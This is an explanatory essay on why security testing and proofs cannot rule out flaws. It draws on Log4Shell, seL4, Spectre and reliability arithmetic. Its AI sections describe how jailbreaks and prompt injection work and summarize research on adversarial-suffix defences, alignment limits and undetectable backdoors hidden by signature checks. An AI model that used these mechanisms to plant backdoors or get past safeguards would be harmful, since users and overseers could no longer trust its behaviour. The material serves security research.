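# The limits of security testing before release, for new software and AI systems

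## What security testing before release is meant to show

Security testing before release is the search for ways to break into or misuse a system while its developers can still change it easily. Developers test operating systems, web services and phone apps this way, and in recent years AI models too. No team can try every input that a system will accept, so some flaws remain after release. Log4Shell, for example, was a flaw in free software that went unnoticed from 2013 to 2021, even though the team behind the software tested it and the tests passed. How much developers can learn from a test about the remaining flaws depends on the kind of test and on who will send inputs to the system after release.

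### Log4Shell

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record events such as sign-ins and failures. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. By December 2021 almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it, according to *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents.

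By July 2013, Log4j already had "lookups", which let whoever configured the library write a placeholder, such as `${sys:user.name}`, that the library would replace with the value. That month, Ko filed a ticket, *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, on the project's public tracker, asking for a lookup that fetched values through JNDI, Java's standard interface for finding named resources, including resources on other machines. One use was to give each web application on a server its own log file. Ko also supplied the code, which the team reviewed and accepted on 18 July.

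In the talk *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?*, Karwasz, the head of Apache's logging project, explains that Log4j was vulnerable because it inserted the message into the line it was about to write before it looked for placeholders to replace. It therefore replaced placeholders inside the message too, and log messages often contain text that strangers have typed. If a stranger typed a JNDI lookup that named their own server, Log4j would contact that server and could load and run code from it. Apache's public advisory, *CVE-2021-44228* (Goers, 2021), describes this in almost the same words.

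Nobody reported the flaw for eight years. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported it privately to Apache. It became public on 9 December, and Apache released a fix the next day. Analysts at the US national vulnerability database scored its severity 10 out of 10.

Log4j's JNDI lookup already had tests. *Disable JNDI by default* (Goers, 2021), a patch written the day after the advisory, edits an existing test file for it. Such a test normally checks that a lookup returns the right value, and the lookup worked as its designers intended. A test would have failed only if it had checked a different requirement, that untrusted text must never trigger a lookup. The project had no explicit threat model to record that requirement. In *Lessons from Log4Shell*, Karwasz recalls that much of the security knowledge "lived in the heads of a few maintainers".

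Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw, though an extensive code audit might have. The Board thought a focused review by someone who knew the security implications of JNDI could have caught it. The volunteers working on the software in 2013 did not have the resources for such a review.

### The terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a system break its security requirements. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a definition from a centre that coordinates the reporting of such flaws, includes flaws caused by design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, as well as by coding mistakes. It also allows the security requirement to be implicit. Log4Shell counts as a vulnerability only if the definition includes both implicit requirements and causes other than coding mistakes.

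An attack vector is a route by which an attacker reaches and uses a vulnerability. With the Log4j vulnerability, any input field could serve as one if its contents were logged. GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, based on an interview with one of the Log4j maintainers, mentions username fields, search boxes and Minecraft chat. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A company that installed a product containing Log4j enlarged its attack surface, often without knowing that the library was there.

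The University of Wisconsin's *Glossary* uses "exploit" only for a successful attack. In everyday use, the word also means the input or program used to carry out the attack, which for Log4Shell was a line of text and a server to respond to it.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the system's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. (NIST's entry for *zero day attack* is narrower and covers only previously unknown flaws.) Log4Shell remained a zero-day for sixteen days after Chen's email. By Karwasz's count, the fix was public on the project's code site for nine of those days, and anyone could have worked out the flaw from it.

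### Accident and attack

A user ran into the central fault of Log4Shell by accident in November 2014, seven years before the vulnerability became public. In *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely*, löser complained that Log4j was interfering with ordinary messages. The library treated the string `${date:now:buhu}`, which löser only wanted to record, as a request for a date in a nonsensical format, and produced an error. Apache Camel, another popular library, used similar strings for its own purposes. "Nobody knows what kind of strings are allowed", löser wrote, and asked for a switch to disable lookups altogether. The project classified the behaviour as a feature and added the switch.

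Accidents happen as often as ordinary use triggers them. A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs it receives in ordinary use, with their frequencies. If a fraction p of those inputs triggers a flaw, N inputs will produce about N × p failures, and if p is small enough, the system can run for years without one. For lookups in messages, p was very small. In *Message lookups should be disabled by default*, the ticket that turned them off, Kozak reported that searches of GitHub and Stack Overflow had found nobody using the feature. For a lookup that named a hostile server, p was effectively zero.

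Attackers search for inputs that work rather than drawing them from that profile. They read source code, study patches and try things until they find one, then send it to every machine they can reach. The effort of finding the input the first time therefore replaces the frequency p in the calculation. Once someone has published the input, nobody else has to make that effort.

The Board's timeline for Log4j covers both uneventful use and attack. The earliest exploitation that the Board could find took place over two days from 1 December 2021, and looked like someone trying out Chen's demonstration. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second. The vulnerable versions were the same ones that had run without known incident in November. Some of the attempts came from researchers scanning for vulnerable machines, and the Board was mildly surprised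 to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though its data was poor. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of harm, but it does show that the previous eight years of uneventful use were weak evidence that the software was secure.

Accidents still matter to security. One definition in NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers a weakness that someone may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". An odd error in ordinary use can be the first visible sign of something worse, but somebody has to recognize it as one. In 2014 the people who looked at löser's ticket correctly saw a compatibility problem, but didn't see that it was also a security problem.

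### How developers look for flaws

In code review, people read the source code, or the design behind it, to find mistakes and bad assumptions. It is the only method that both Apache's developers and the Board thought might have caught Log4Shell. How well it works depends largely on how much the reviewer knows about what can go wrong.

Fuzzing means automatically running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures, usually crashes. As late as September 2023, Log4j had only unit tests, which check single components, and integration tests, which check components in combination. According to Karwasz, it had added fuzzing a year later. A fuzzer detects only what its operators have told it to count as a failure. A lookup that contacts another machine and returns normally is not a crash, so a fuzzer could have generated the string that triggered the vulnerability and moved on to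 the next one.

Penetration testers are specialists who try to break into a running system with the owner's permission, typically within an agreed scope and a fixed number of days. Red teaming is a broader term for any authorized attack on a system, by people or programs, to find its flaws. A red team often plays a particular adversary with a goal and may combine any methods of attack to reach it. In AI work, "red teaming" covers almost any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave.

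Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, notes that this is easier when developers write the program and its proof together, and that software with no implementation flaws can still do the wrong thing because of its design. For example, a correct proof in 2014 that Log4j replaced lookups exactly as specified would not have removed the Log4Shell vulnerability.

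A staged rollout releases a system to successively larger groups, with a check between stages, so that the developer can return users to the earlier version if something breaks. It collects evidence from real use, so it is good at catching accidents. It would have done little against Log4Shell, because nobody is known to have attacked the vulnerable feature in its early years. Apache also could not have recalled the software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025), the security company Sonatype found that 13% of that year's Log4j downloads were still vulnerable, four years after the fix.

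### AI models

A large language model is software, but most of its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and very little from instructions that a programmer wrote. Attacks and defences therefore have their own terms. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, email or other material that the model will read for somebody else, and the model treats the text as an instruction.

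Prompt injection resembles Log4Shell in that a system acts on text it should only have recorded or read, but the repairs differ. Kozak's ticket described the behaviour behind Log4Shell, and Apache could turn it off in one place, although it took four releases in December 2021 to deal with this flaw and the others that researchers found once they were looking. With a model, there is usually no line of code responsible. Instructions and data reach it as one stream of text, and its tendency to obey a planted sentence is spread across the same parameters that let it follow its user's wishes. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train the model to refuse it, but the training may not work on a reworded version and may make the model refuse harmless requests as well. Because developers usually run models with some randomness, a prompt that has failed ten times can succeed on the eleventh, which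 makes it hard to confirm that a repair has worked.

Developers can apply ordinary patches only to the code around the model, such as a filter or a limit on which files and tools the model can reach. These patches can contain a flaw in the model very effectively, but they don't remove it.

### What a new system lacks

All of this is harder with a new system. It has no record of use, so testers have to guess its operational profile. It also has no catalogue of past attacks, so they borrow ideas from older systems. Some names for attacks on AI systems reflect this. "Jailbreak" comes from phones, and "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Starting with borrowed ideas is sensible, but it leads testers towards new versions of old attacks, and they may never try an attack that has no precedent.

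A familiar product can be novel in this sense when it gains a new feature. Log4j was more than a decade old by 2013, but its JNDI lookup was new and brought a new danger. The public research on attacking Java programs through JNDI that the Board lists dates from 2015 to 2019, and includes a 2016 conference talk on using JNDI lookups to run arbitrary code. The people who reviewed Ko's patch could not have used any of it. The Board's view that a focused review could have caught the flaw therefore seems a little generous, although a reviewer would only have needed to suspect that a stranger's text might reach a lookup, not to know the whole attack. Even after an attack is published, someone still has to check each product for it, and another five years passed after the 2016 talk before anyone reported the connection to Log4j.

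### What a test report can claim

The most modest claim in a test report is "we found these flaws". It is easy to check, because each reported flaw can be tested. Since July 2024 Apache's logging project has paid outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. By Karwasz's count, the programme has brought in 140 reports on three libraries, of which 10 led to entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Those ten flaws were real, but the figure doesn't measure how many others remain, so readers could find it either reassuring or worrying.

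A claim that flaws are rare must specify which inputs they are rare among and who sends those inputs. For ordinary traffic, the claim would have been true of the JNDI flaw until it was discovered, but it would have given no protection once attackers learned of the flaw. To support a claim about attacks, a tester has to show that the search for flaws resembled an attacker's search, which is much harder to show than a count of failures.

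Users would like to hear that software has no vulnerabilities, but that is the hardest claim to support. Spring argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is, in practice, essentially unlimited, because no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. The security writer Dan Geer, whom Spring quotes, has by contrast thought vulnerabilities scarce enough for one buyer to corner the market. Spring's argument still allows for a proof that a particular program has no vulnerabilities of a given kind, under stated assumptions.

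Apache's logging team is working towards a machine-readable guarantee, for the software's users, of "no known exploitable vulnerabilities". This would help a company decide what to update, but it is easy to misread as a guarantee that there are no vulnerabilities at all. It covers only flaws that somebody has already reported, which did not include Log4Shell on 23 November 2021, the day before Chen's email.

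## Why exhaustive testing is impossible, and what proof can do instead

To rule out unreported flaws, a developer would have to test every input or prove that none of them triggers a flaw. Nobody can test every input to any sizable program. Proofs that cover every input exist for some programs, but they take a lot of work and hold only under stated assumptions.

### Counting the inputs

A function of two 64-bit numbers, such as one that divides the first by the second, has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take about 10^22 years, roughly 800 billion times the age of the universe. A language model has far more possible inputs. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 different prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but testers can't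 skip those, because some working jailbreaks contain long runs of gibberish.

Many programs also store information about what happened earlier, so the same input can have a different effect the second time. Spring counts the possible states of a program that can use 3.5 GB of memory, which a mid-range phone can supply, and gets a number with more than eight billion digits. Timing multiplies the cases further, because if two parts of a program run at once and each takes 20 steps, the steps can interleave in about 138 billion orders. Thirty on/off settings make about a billion configurations, and a flaw may appear in only one of them.

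*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) repeats the computer scientist John Rushby's explanation of why engineers don't need to test a bridge under every possible load, while programmers can't rely on testing only some inputs. A bridge behaves continuously, so tests at a few critical points predict how the rest will behave. In software, changing one bit can send the program down a completely different path. If a function fails only when its input equals one particular 64-bit number, a random test has about one chance in 18 quintillion of finding the failure.

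Because testers can't try every input, they group inputs that they expect the program to treat alike and try a few from each group. This catches many ordinary mistakes, but the program may not treat all the inputs in a group alike. Someone testing Log4j would have seen a message containing a lookup as ordinary text, although the program handled it differently.

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of programming theory, said at a NATO conference in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." This is true of nearly all software, though testers can check every input of a very small function. A function of one 32-bit number has only 4.3 billion inputs, and a computer can try them all in seconds, although the tester still needs a way to recognize a wrong answer. For larger programs, tests that find no bugs can support a statistical estimate of how rare failures are, but they can't show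 that there are none.

### Rice's theorem

Another idea is to write a tool that reads a program and reports whether it is secure, without running it on every input. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem showing that no such tool can give the correct answer for every program. The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

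The proof builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing had shown to be unsolvable in 1936. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. When D is given its own text, H's result about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

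Next, suppose a program S could always tell whether a program ever sends out the user's password. For any program P and input n, we can write a program Q that runs P on n, with P cut off from the network, and then sends out the password. Q sends the password if and only if P stops on n. S could therefore solve the halting problem by examining Q, so S cannot exist either. With small changes, the same construction works for every other property the theorem covers.

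The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but a developer needs an answer about only one. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a person or a machine constructs a proof about a particular program and a small, trusted program checks every step. The theorem also allows automatic tools that make some errors. Böhme (2024) explains in *Guarantees in Security* that some tools report flaws that don't exist, and others miss flaws that do.

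Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program running on its own must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. The question is therefore decidable in principle for real machines, but the number of states has billions of digits, which makes this approach impractical. Spring adds that a network connection acts like unlimited memory because the program can read from it and write to it indefinitely.

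Spring's conclusion that there are always more vulnerabilities to find doesn't follow. Spring treats "undecidable" as if it meant "uncountable", but the set of programs that stop is countable and still undecidable. More importantly, the lack of a general test for vulnerabilities does not mean that any particular program has one. This objection doesn't undermine Spring's practical advice to invest in fast patching and resilient systems, which requires only that nobody will find all the flaws in the software people actually use.

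### The seL4 kernel

The best-known program with a proof is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel has complete control of the machine, so a flaw in it can expose everything that runs on it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows.

They described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification sets out what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third level is the C code that runs. Using Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, they proved that each level "refines" the one above it, meaning that the upper level permits everything the lower level can do. The model lets programs running on the kernel do anything, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as buggy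 ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, no such program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code for low-level instructions that C cannot express. Trustworthy Systems, its research group, counts 7,500 lines of the C as verified. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into research and reusable tools. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

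Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many were also serious enough to crash the kernel or make it vulnerable. Student projects are not a full testing campaign, so the comparison somewhat overstates the proof's advantage over testing.

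The later record is stronger evidence. seL4's page on its proofs reports no functional defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. The project is reporting on its own product, but both kinds of code are in the same kernel, so it is hard to attribute the difference to luck or unusually careful programmers.

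The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the C code, so their users no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must still be trusted, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. Such a device could overwrite the kernel. Reviewers can use this list to decide where to look.

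The specification can also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the kernel has exactly the bugs in its specification. The specification is a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about, but it is not easy to read. According to Böhme, Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand the proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

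A gap remains between the specification and the manual that programmers read. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) gives the example of a call that makes a program wait for a signal from another program. The manual implies certain things about the waiting program's state when the wait ends, but nobody had proved that the specification guarantees them. Sison's group had nearly finished such proofs for a few cases.

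Changing verified software also means updating its proof. Klein and colleagues added one simple call to the kernel in a day and adjusted the proof in less than a week. A larger set of features took several months to build and one and a half to two person-years to re-verify. That much work is tolerable for a kernel that changes slowly, but most commercial software changes much faster.

### Bugs in verified systems

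Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in software that already had proofs of correctness. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers. Such software is hard to write because messages get lost and machines fail. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading code and testing.

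None of the 16 bugs were in the verified protocols, although the researchers had searched for protocol bugs in particular. Eleven were in the "shim", a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those bugs could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The remaining two were in specifications.

Most of the shim bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. In Verdi, a client could put a line break and a second command in a record's name, and the server would run the second command. Log4Shell worked in much the same way.

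The study covered only three prototypes and 16 bugs, and it excluded bugs in operating systems and hardware. But even mature unverified systems of this kind have many protocol bugs, so the absence of such bugs here is good evidence that the proofs worked. Testers of verified software can start with the kinds of components that were faulty, which typically had only a few hundred lines. A testing kit that Fonseca and colleagues built for these components could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

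### Spectre

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of flaws in most modern processors. These processors save time by predicting the result of a check before it is ready and executing instructions based on that prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results of those instructions.

Suppose that a secret lies just past the end of a list, and that a program checks that every requested position is inside the list. An attacker requests valid positions many times, which trains the processor to predict that the check will pass, and then requests the position of the secret. The processor reads the secret byte before the check finishes. If the program then uses that byte to look something up in a second table, the processor also loads the matching table entry into its cache, a small, fast memory. The processor soon detects the wrong prediction and discards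 the results, but the entry stays in the cache. The attacker then measures how long each of the 256 possible entries takes to read and learns the secret byte from which one is fast.

A timing attack can succeed even when nothing in a program's source code is wrong, because the code specifies what the program computes but not how long each step takes. Such an attack can leak secrets between programs on the seL4 kernel, even though a 2013 proof shows that information in the kernel flows only where the security policy permits. The proof is still valid, but its model of the machine does not include time.

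The researchers who wrote the proof knew about this gap. Their institute, NICTA (2013), had already warned in slides that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels". So Böhme isn't quite fair to them in presenting the missing requirement as an "unknown unknown", one that nobody recognized until someone exploited its absence. They could not have known, though, that someone would find such a practical way to exploit the gap in nearly every computer on the market.

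Closing the gap has taken years and is not finished. A kernel can stop these leaks if it clears the processor's hidden state whenever it switches between programs and makes each switch take the same time. Sison reports that the Intel-type and Arm processors researchers examined had no instruction for clearing much of this state. An experimental processor design now has the necessary features, and Sison's group is working on a proof for seL4 that depends on them.

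### Herley's argument

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can establish that a system is secure. Calling a system secure means claiming that certain bad things will not happen to it. A break-in shows that the system was insecure, but the absence of one shows only that nobody has broken in yet. The Log4j vulnerability, for example, went unreported for eight years.

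Herley mainly applied this to security advice. An expert's claim that users must change their passwords regularly to be secure could be refuted only by finding a user who is secure without doing so, and nobody can observe that a user is secure. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show the account was secure. As new attacks appear, experts add measures to the list of what users must do, and no evidence can show that a measure is unnecessary. By contrast, a single successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient.

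The argument is valid, but only for claims with no time limit. The claim "nobody will break into this system" can never be confirmed, but if "this year" is added, it can be checked on 31 December. Herley explicitly allows for this. Developers can therefore make security claims that evidence could support or refute, provided they specify a period and an outcome that someone would notice.

Proof doesn't rely on observation, but Herley argues that every proof of security starts from assumptions about what attackers cannot do, and that a successful attack can show those assumptions to be false. Herley and van Oorschot go further in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, arguing that nobody can rigorously prove that a real system is invulnerable to all attacks. Böhme accepts this but finds it less discouraging than they do, since each successful attack shows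 researchers which assumption to repair. The work on timing in seL4 is an example, though it also shows how slow a repair can be.

Herley's argument rules out certainty, but release decisions rarely depend on it. If skilled people have spent a year attacking a system for large rewards and failed, it deserves more trust than a system nobody has tried to attack, and this is consistent with Herley's argument.

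### AI models

A proof needs a specification, and there isn't one for the property developers most want from a language model, that it never gives harmful help. The same explanation of a chemical reaction can help a student or a poisoner, and the text alone may not show which one is asking. Someone can also split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. A formal definition would have to sort every possible conversation into harmful and harmless, and people disagree about many of them. A developer could define "harmful" as whatever a particular filter flags, but the proof would then rely on a definition that includes all of the filter's mistakes.

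Researchers can verify properties of neural networks when those properties can be stated numerically. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 small networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units that are either on or off for a given input, giving up to 2^300 combinations. Their tool eliminated most of these without trying them individually. It proved, for example, that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. The researchers also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Later tools handle networks with millions of parameters, but large language models have many billions.

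Much of the other work certifies that small changes to an input can't change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had a network classify many noisy copies of an image and took the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no small change to the image can change it, apart from a small chance of statistical error. The method gave correct, certified answers for 49% of the test images from ImageNet, a standard collection. The permitted change was tiny, about the same as changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range.

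Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, applied a similar idea to text. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd tokens to the end of a harmful request. Their method deletes tokens from the end one at a time, runs a safety filter on each shortened version and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more tokens than the method deletes, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method rejects the disguised request whenever the filter would have caught the original. This is a guarantee, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the request.

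Two theoretical papers suggest that broader guarantees will be hard to get. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text and a badly behaved one, which has a small weight α. Safety training reduces α but, they assume, never to zero. They also assume that the two sources remain distinguishable, so that a sentence typical of the bad source is on average e^β times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. The model continues whatever text it receives, so each such sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad source by about e^β. After roughly ln(1/α)/β sentences, the bad source is as likely as the good one. If α is one in a million and β is 1, this takes 14 sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only seven more.

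The mathematics is sound, but nobody knows how well real models match the assumptions. Training might make a model more cautious as a prompt becomes more suspicious, but this mixture would not become more cautious. The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists, and it doesn't account for filters that check the model's output. It is a good reason to doubt that training alone can eliminate jailbreaks, but it doesn't prove that any particular product can be jailbroken.

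*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how a dishonest company could hide a backdoor in a classifier it trains for a client. Anyone with a secret key could then change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. In one construction, the classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid digital signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the key, so testers will never find an input on which the classifier misbehaves, even by comparing it with a copy that has no backdoor. This assumes only that secure signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does.

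Testers who can read every parameter would spot that signature check, so the paper gives a second construction that hides the backdoor in the random numbers used in training. This construction works for certain simple kinds of network and relies on stronger assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The paper does not extend it to large language models trained in the usual way. Both results assume a dishonest trainer, so they don't show that accidental flaws are equally well hidden. A buyer who can only send a model inputs and look at the answers should still take the first result seriously.

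Developers can still prove properties of the software around a model. For example, seL4's proofs support running untrusted programs next to critical ones, and a developer could treat a model as an untrusted program. A proof might then show that the model cannot read a certain file, whatever its prompt contains, but it could not show that the model's answers are harmless.

### Proofs written by AI

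AI is making it easier to prove things about ordinary software. De Moura (*Lean*, March 2026) reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had rewritten zlib, a compression library, and proved the new version correct. The AI used Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, and de Moura is Lean's chief architect. Users don't have to trust the AI, because a small program checks the proof and several groups have written independent versions of that checker.

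They do have to read the theorem. The version on the Lean language's own site (Lean, 2026) guarantees that compressing any data at any compression level and then decompressing the result returns the original, provided that the data fits within a size limit. That is what most users want from a compression library. But an attacker would probably send a malformed file that the compressor never produced, which the theorem doesn't cover.

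An outside tester soon fuzzed the library. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how this exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, report a total of two bugs in 105 million executions, both outside the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern nine years earlier in proofs written by people.

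Larger programs are harder to prove correct. De Moura's February 2026 essay, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, noted that AI agents had built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000, but that AI could not yet prove it correct. CompCert, a C compiler with a human-written proof, shows that such a proof is worth having. Testers spent six years of processor time on CompCert, and its 2011 development version was the only compiler they tested that they did not catch compiling a program wrongly.

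The seL4 proof is now a benchmark for AI. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set drawn from seL4. That percentage doesn't measure how much work the system would have saved, because the benchmark supplies the statements to prove, and Klein and colleagues had to find them. In the larger of their two proof steps, 80% of the effort went into invariants, the facts that must remain true throughout every operation. A kernel proof would also be incomplete with a fifth of its theorems missing.

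AI agents have started to write specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems about it with almost no human involvement. On three real codebases, they produced more than 1,200 checked theorems. They also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, which is useful whatever the theorems are worth. But a proof checker can't check whether a specification describes what users need, and an agent that works from the code can easily specify what the program already does, including its mistakes. Someone who knows what the program is for still has to read the specifications, and agents can now write them faster than people can read them.

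## What can be inferred from tests that find no flaw

Most software has no proof of correctness, so developers rely on tests, nearly all of which pass by the time of release. A long run of passes is evidence that failures are rare, and standard methods can be used to calculate how rare. The calculated rate applies only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs, which is a serious limit when an attacker chooses the inputs.

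### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a program fails on an unknown fraction p of the inputs it will receive, and testers draw n inputs at random from the same source. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is small when p is large. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out the true p, so after n passes they rule out every p for which (1 − p)^n is below 0.05. The largest failure rate they can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

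For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−np) falls to 0.05 when np is about 3. After 1,000 clean tests, the exact formula gives 0.299% and the approximation gives 0.3%.

The "95% confidence" in this bound means that if p were above the bound, at least 95% of such test runs would have caught a failure. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound, which would depend on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

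Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% changes the bound to about 6.9/n, so keeping the same bound takes a little more than twice as many tests. Establishing a lower failure rate takes many more, since a bound ten times smaller needs ten times as many tests. If a test fails and the developer fixes the bug, the count strictly has to start again, because the repaired program is a different program.

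The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that p stays fixed and that the testers recognize every failure. If a program always treats an input the same way, running that input a thousand times counts as one test. These conditions are manageable for modest targets. Showing that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million takes three million tests without a failure, which a computer running 1,000 a second finishes in under an hour. The same arithmetic helps set the number of users in a canary release.

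### One failure in a billion hours

Designers of aircraft controls have aimed for far lower failure rates. Showing that a system meets a target of one failure per 10^9 hours takes about 3 × 10^9 hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines would need 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined ways to establish very high reliability without impractically long testing, and found that none helped enough. Their main example was a target of a 10^-9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10^10 hours. At that rate, the first failure would take 1.1 million years of testing on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow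 more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

Testing faster than real time helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. If it receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at the same speed would save no time.

Testers also fix the bugs they find, and "reliability growth" models are meant to account for the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug they had to remove would take between 45,000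 and 680,000 years.

Redundancy works well for hardware, so engineers have tried it for software too. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority result. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. If the versions fail independently, a given pair fails together on one run in 10^12. There are three pairs, so the system fails with probability 3 × 10^-12 per run, or about 10^-8 per hour. Testers could confirm the one-in-a-million figure for each version in five weeks, so it seems they could also establish the system's extremely low failure rate.

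If failures are not independent, however, the hourly figure could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Hardware parts in separate boxes usually wear out for unrelated reasons, but programmers who work from the same specification can make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

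A team also can't show by testing that its own versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they are independent, they would fail together about once in 10^10 hours. Even if they failed together a thousand times as often, once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Separate versions may well make a system more reliable, but nobody can measure by how much when failures are this rare.

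Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept reliability targets low enough for tests to confirm or give up on confirming reliability by experiment. Running time is less of an obstacle now than it was in 1993. A company with a million spare processors could run a simulated system for a total of 3 × 10^9 hours in about four months. But it would also need hundreds of thousands of years' worth of realistic inputs and a way to check every answer, which more processors don't provide.

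### An even chance of as long again

Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, asked what to believe about a program after a test with no failures. Suppose the program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that it runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). They assumed a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible before the test. After t hours without a failure, the plausibility of each λ is proportional to e^(−λt).

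The chance of a further s hours without failure is the average of e^(−λs), weighted by those plausibilities:

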